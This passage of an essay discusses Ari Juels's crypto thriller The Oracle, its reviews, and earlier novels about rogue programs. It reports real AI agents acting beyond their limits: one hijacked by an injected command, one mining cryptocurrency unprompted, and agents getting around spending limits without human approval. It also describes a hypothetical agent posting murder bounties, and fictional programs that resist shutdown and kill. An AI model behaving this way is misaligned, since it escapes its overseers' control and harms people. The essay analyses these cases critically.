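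In the same interview he was fairly optimistic about AI doomsday scenarios but stressed that he was no expert on them. He compared them to the Y2K bug, which people feared would make computers fail on 1 January 2000 because many stored the year as two digits. He credited "hidden circuit breakers" with preventing those disasters, and he expects they would also help if an AI agent went rogue.

The analogy is weaker than he makes it sound. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing their software before the deadline, so the quiet New Year may be evidence of good preparation rather than hidden safeguards. Some countries did much less and also had few serious problems, which supports his view. But the Y2K bug had a known date and couldn't adapt to the fixes, while an AI agent might. Many of the financial system's circuit breakers are also in banks, which can halt or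 reverse a payment, and blockchains largely leave out such controls by design.

By 2025 Juels was putting more weight on that last point. He and Bill Marino of the University of Cambridge argue in their position paper that cryptocurrency gives AI agents new ways to cause harm, which they call autonomy, anonymity and automaticity. Autonomy makes an agent's transactions and contracts hard to stop or undo. Anonymity makes them hard to trace to a particular agent, or even to recognize as the work of an AI. Automaticity lets an agent recruit strangers, who can rely on the contract for payment and may not know their client is an AI.

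Their real examples are less dramatic. Besides Lobstar Wilde's accidental $450,000 tip, they cite an agent called AIxbt that lost $100,000 worth of ether when an attacker slipped it a command. Alibaba researchers found that one of their agents had started mining cryptocurrency without being told to. Only the Alibaba agent sought money on its own initiative, and it didn't hire anybody.

In the novel, people misuse a program. Marino and Juels discuss human misuse too, but they worry mainly about agents that choose harmful actions themselves. In a hypothetical case they describe, an owner tells an agent to increase its holdings, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme, bets the proceeds on the deaths of politicians and then posts a bounty on them. The contract is much like the one in the novel, but the client is an AI, and the killer may not know that.

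An oracle that refuses to judge bounties would work equally well against either client. Most of the paper's other proposals are aimed at agents. Developers would test the agents for harmful uses of cryptocurrency before release, limit their spending and require a person to approve unusual payments. These measures would not stop the Delphians, because they would approve the payment.

Marino and Juels acknowledge the objection that these are familiar cryptocurrency crimes with a new perpetrator. They answer that AI agents can operate at a scale people can't, and may pursue money as a means to some other goal without anyone intending it. That seems to me a valid reason for concern, though it mainly makes the danger larger and harder to predict rather than new. Human approval may not be a dependable safeguard. Juels and his group have since studied it, and a November 2026 CoinDesk headline reports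 that AI agents got around spending limits without human approval.

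## Reviews, and earlier fiction about programs that act on their own

Most reviewers of *The Oracle* came from technology or finance, and they wondered whether the Delphians' contract could exist. A columnist at a cryptocurrency news site, a journalist who covers privacy and an analyst at Hungary's central bank each wrote a full review. All three liked the book but disagreed about how hard it is to read and what it is about.

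### The reviewers

The Blockworks columnist, who studied Russian literature and writes about cryptocurrency as a skeptical outsider, praises Juels for getting the technology right and giving it a real purpose in the plot. But the book contains so much explanation that the columnist checked the cover a few times to make sure it was a novel.

The columnist finds the kidnapping silly because the mafia family already has a computer prodigy who could make the millions herself. The columnist still likes the book overall, calling it "a cheerful thriller", and wanted more of the Greek chapters.

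The complaint about suspense is that the turning points often come down to pressing buttons. This is harder to fix than the kidnapping, because the contract doesn't chase anyone and the hero can fight it only at a keyboard. The danger has to come from the people around the contract, which may be why the book needs a mafia family.

Wendy Grossman, who has written about computers, freedom and privacy since 1991, calls the tension real "both within and without the novel" in net.wars. She traces the novel's idea back to BlackNet, an anonymous market for government secrets that Timothy May proposed in 1994. She found the contract credible enough that she was relieved when Juels said nobody could build it yet. She says the ancient and cryptographic details "remain stubbornly complex", but that a reader who panics at the thought of math can still follow the story.

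Blanka Kovács reviewed the novel for the *Financial and Economic Review*, the Hungarian central bank's journal, in June 2024. In a footnote, she gives Juels's h-index, a measure of how often other researchers cite someone's work, as 100 and explains that 20 to 30 already indicates international recognition.

Kovács finds the technical explanations easy to understand but thinks they suit readers with more than average interest in the subject. She recommends the book to people interested in technology and finance, and reminds them that it is science fiction. Unlike the other reviewers, she also sees the book as raising the question of whether smart contracts that anyone can use are safe for everyone or only for skilled professionals.

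Kovács takes the novel's overall message to be that technology is neutral and people can use it for good or bad. The plot supports her up to a point, since a similar contract could insure a farmer or pay a murderer. But the murderer benefits more from such a contract, because the farmer could go to court over an unpaid claim and the murderer couldn't. Juels's proposals for safer oracles also assume that designers can influence who benefits.

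The Blockworks columnist thinks the book is really about how unchangeable a blockchain should be. On this reading, the FBI's request to deceive the oracle is a fictional version of the 2016 dispute over The DAO. Grossman is more interested in what criminals could do with anonymous payments. Both readings fit, because the property the hero defends also protects the bounty.

The reviewers' differing views on the book's difficulty can be reconciled, because a reader can follow the chase and the hunt for the stolen art without understanding a multi-block flash loan. But all three reviewers knew the field or wrote for readers who did, so their reviews are a poor guide to what someone who just wanted a murder story would think of the book.

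A recommendation on BookDNA, a site where authors pick favorite books, comes a little closer to a typical thriller reader's view, though its writer chose the novel for a list about the future of money. He had met Juels and started the book "out of polite interest", then couldn't put it down. He found the characters "very human and believable", whereas Kovács treats them more as representatives of the industry's subcultures.

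### Press coverage and endorsements

Financial and cryptocurrency outlets provided most of the press coverage. Bloomberg's crypto newsletter ran Kharif's article five days before publication, and CoinDesk published its interview on 1 March 2024. The press page on Juels's website also lists an April interview on CNBC's *Crypto World* and a June interview with the *Chosun Daily*, a South Korean newspaper. In the Korean headline, he responds to the suggestion that he is Satoshi, Bitcoin's unknown creator. Epicenter devoted a podcast episode to the novel's premise.

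Journalists mostly asked whether the premise could come true. Juels's answer did not reassure Kharif, who reported his hope that safeguards would be ready before the contracts were and ended with "Nothing to worry about, then." CoinDesk was calmer, calling such contracts "a distant threat" and Juels "cautiously optimistic" that designing guardrails early could prevent problems. In the novel, someone describes a fictional CoinDesk article about the contracts as "not superaccurate".

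Searches found no reviews in *Publishers Weekly*, *Kirkus*, *Library Journal*, *Booklist* or the science fiction magazine *Locus*. From these magazines, Juels lists only a notice in *Publishers Weekly*, under science fiction, fantasy and horror. His list is weak evidence by itself that no others exist, because it is selective and also omits the reviews by Blockworks, Grossman and Kovács. Librarians and booksellers use the trade magazines to choose what to order, so without their reviews a book from a small imprint will struggle to reach people who don't already follow blockchains. Juels's first novel, *Tetraktys*, did get an article in the *Boston Globe*.

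Five people endorsed the book, according to Target's product page, and all of them have professional ties to Juels:

- **Sergey Nazarov** runs Chainlink Labs, where Juels works. He wonders whether Juels "himself should be considered an oracle".
- **Martha Pollack** was president of Juels's university, Cornell. She calls the novel a "witty primer" on blockchains and their moral problems.
- **Vitalik Buterin**, who appears in the novel, wrote a 2023 research paper with Juels and several others. His endorsement praises Juels as a researcher and doesn't mention the book.
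- **Emin Gün Sirer**, who runs the blockchain company Ava Labs, was a professor at Cornell and helped direct IC3, the blockchain research group that Juels co-directs.
- **Laurence Moroney**, then at Google, wrote the 2024 article on AI safety for smart contracts with Juels. His is the longest endorsement and calls the book "a roller-coaster thriller".

Publishers often ask an author's friends and colleagues for endorsements, so these five aren't improper. They are good evidence that Juels knows his subject but weak evidence that the novel is exciting. Blockworks has an author page for Juels, which suggests that its reviewer also had some connection to him, though the review jokes about the kidnapping and doesn't read like a favor.

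### Four earlier novels

None of the three reviewers compares *The Oracle* with older fiction about programs that escape control, though novelists had been writing such stories for almost sixty years. D. F. Jones's *Colossus* (1966) is about a military computer, and John Brunner's *The Shockwave Rider* (1975) introduced the word "worm" for a program that spreads through a network. In Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), a student's experiment gets loose, and in Daniel Suarez's *Daemon* (2006), software carries out a dead man's plans.

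A few people had connected this kind of fiction with smart contracts before Juels's novel. The blog post *blockchain thinkers and smart contracts* (2015) named *Daemon* and two novels by Charles Stross, *Accelerando* and *Glasshouse*, as works that had already dealt with self-executing contracts. The post appeared five months before Juels and his co-authors released their paper on criminal contracts.

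| Novel | Whose goals does the program serve? | How does it learn about the world? | How does it act physically? | Why can't people switch it off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Colossus* | Its government's at first, then its own | Cameras, microphones and a tapped hotline | It fires nuclear missiles and orders people to kill | Its makers built it to be impregnable, and it retaliates |
| *The Shockwave Rider* | Its author's | Records on the computer network | It hardly does; it releases secrets and controls money | Removing one of the worms would mean dismantling the network |
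| *The Adolescence of P-1* | Its own, above all survival | Computers and telephone systems it has broken into | It misleads a flight controller and sets off explosives | It copies itself to thousands of computers |
| *Daemon* | Its dead author's | News, obituaries and its human followers | It uses driverless vehicles and followers who kill | It runs on many computers and threatens the companies it has infected |
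| *The Oracle* | The Delphians' | An oracle that reads the news | It doesn't; it pays whoever commits the murder | Many independent computers run it, and its makers cannot change it |

In *Colossus*, the American government gives a computer in the Rocky Mountains irreversible control of its nuclear weapons, believing that an unemotional machine will keep the peace better than people. Colossus finds a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and the two demand a permanent connection. When their governments cut the link, each computer fires a missile at the other's country. They then take over the world. When engineers secretly begin disabling warheads during maintenance, Colossus notices, detonates one in its silo and destroys Los Angeles as punishment.

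Jones's government and Juels's Delphians both give up control on purpose. The government wants the Soviet Union to know that no president can lose his nerve, and the Delphians want killers to know that no client can refuse to pay. Neither promise would be believable if anyone could take it back by switching the system off.

Brunner is much friendlier to unstoppable programs than *The Oracle*, whose readers want somebody to stop the program. Brunner's readers hope that nobody will stop the worms written by his hero, Nick Haflinger, an extraordinary hacker and a fugitive from a secret government school. One worm protects Hearing Aid, a telephone line where people can confess anything without the government listening, and nobody can remove it without dismantling the whole network. Another, released later, publishes the government's secrets and sends the details of official crimes to the people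 they harmed most.

*The Shockwave Rider* also has a Delphi pool, a public betting market on future events. Brunner probably took the name from the Delphi method, a way of combining experts' forecasts that the RAND Corporation developed and named after the Greek shrine. His novel included Delphi, betting on events, and software that nobody can remove almost fifty years before Juels's, although Brunner didn't combine them into a bounty.

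P-1 is the earlier program least like the rogue contract. Gregory Burgess, a student at the University of Waterloo, writes software that breaks into other computers, copies itself and learns from its failures. He tries to kill it, gets no response and assumes he has succeeded. Three years later it contacts him in fluent English. By then it has taken over nearly every computer in the United States, giving it 5,800 megabytes of memory.

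P-1 explains that Burgess's instructions to find more computers and avoid detection worked like hunger and fear, and that a wish to survive grew out of them, though nobody gave it that wish directly. When an investigator becomes a threat, P-1 alters a flight controller's screen so that the controller unknowingly directs the investigator's plane into the ground. P-1 has more in common with the AI agents in Juels's later research than with anything in The Oracle.

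### *Daemon*

Daniel Suarez's novel *Daemon* is the closest in plot to *The Oracle*. Matthew Sobol, a celebrated designer of computer games, dies of brain cancer and leaves dormant programs on computers around the internet. According to TV Tropes, one of them reads Sobol's obituary and activates the others. The programs, together called the Daemon, first kill two programmers who unknowingly helped build them. The Daemon then secretly takes over hundreds of companies and uses their money to recruit followers, some of whom commit more murders, including a worldwide purge of spammers.

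Death notices matter in both novels. Sobol's obituary starts the killing, while a target's obituary lets the Delphians' contract pay for a killing that has already happened. The Daemon's first task is also much easier. It has to recognize the death of one famous man, its creator, so a simple search for a few words might be enough. The Delphians' contract also has to decide which of several strangers deserves the money.

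Sobol is dead, so the police cannot question him or offer him a deal. But as Palo Alto Networks' *The Cybersecurity Canon* points out, a dead man needs living people to do his bidding. The Daemon chooses them carefully. Brian Gragg, a young criminal, qualifies by beating a hidden level in one of Sobol's games. The Daemon also gets a convicted killer, Charles Mosely, out of prison and gives him a new identity. Mosely asks it to find and protect his missing son, and it does.

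The Daemon behaves something like an employer, with an entrance test and benefits. Its followers have to trust it to keep its promises, and it can punish them if they fail. The Delphians' contract doesn't select anybody, and a stranger can earn the reward without dealing with the Delphians. Juels's main addition to Suarez's plot is payment without trust, which makes the conspiracy much smaller. It needs a published program and a deposit instead of the hundreds of infected companies that support Suarez's killers.

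Suarez's program acts more spectacularly, through driverless cars and riderless motorcycles armed with swords. Even so, the reviewer in Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2010) thought that he "gets it right". The reviewer found most earlier stories about computers taking over implausible or laughable because they gave computers human powers or imaginary ways to influence the physical world. *The Oracle* does even better by that standard, since its contract has no physical powers.

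Mal Warwick on Books calls the Daemon a "narrow AI", meaning software that can do particular tasks but has no general intelligence. That seems right about its goals, since they remain Sobol's, but it can respond to events far more flexibly than a smart contract can. The Delphians' contract only processes news reports, while the Daemon recruits a television reporter, who spreads its propaganda.

*Daemon* seems to have reached far more readers than *The Oracle*. Suarez first published it under his own name spelled backwards, but a large publisher reissued it in 2009, and Penguin Random House now markets it as a *New York Times* bestseller. It also got a starred review in *Publishers Weekly*, which *The Oracle* did not. A thriller can evidently reach a general audience despite heavy technical language. The reviewer at Mal Warwick on Books wrote that the jargon "flew far over my head" but still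 gave the book five stars.

A blogger who reread *Daemon* for a 2026 post of the same title estimates that about 90% of the novel has come true. Nobody can measure that exactly, and the estimate gives the novel too much credit for its motorcycles. But driverless cars and software that understands speech are now ordinary products. Like Juels, the author of *Daemon* combined existing technologies, which gives a novelist a better chance of being right than a plot that requires a computer to become conscious.

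### A public program with no aims of its own

P-1, the Daemon and Brunner's worms all run on computers whose owners didn't agree to run them and would gladly remove them if they could. The rogue contract instead runs on a blockchain, whose operators choose to run its software and want to keep the payments and insurance contracts stored alongside the bounty. The Delphians don't have to break into anything or hide their program, because it sits in a public record that nobody controls.

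The machines in *Colossus* and *P-1* are frightening because they have aims of their own, which Juels's contract lacks. It doesn't want the developer dead, and it wouldn't resist if the FBI found a way to empty it. Colossus answers sabotage with a nuclear missile, and in Suarez's novel the government holds back because it fears what the Daemon might do to infected companies. The developer and the FBI can try one idea after another against the contract without provoking it, although the Delphians might respond.

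A program with no aims also can't be persuaded. P-1 eventually lets soldiers into the building where it runs because Burgess and others convince it that resistance would cost lives. Forbin, the scientist who built Colossus, can at least argue with it. Juels's developer can't plead or bargain with the contract for his life, so he has to look for the people who wrote it.
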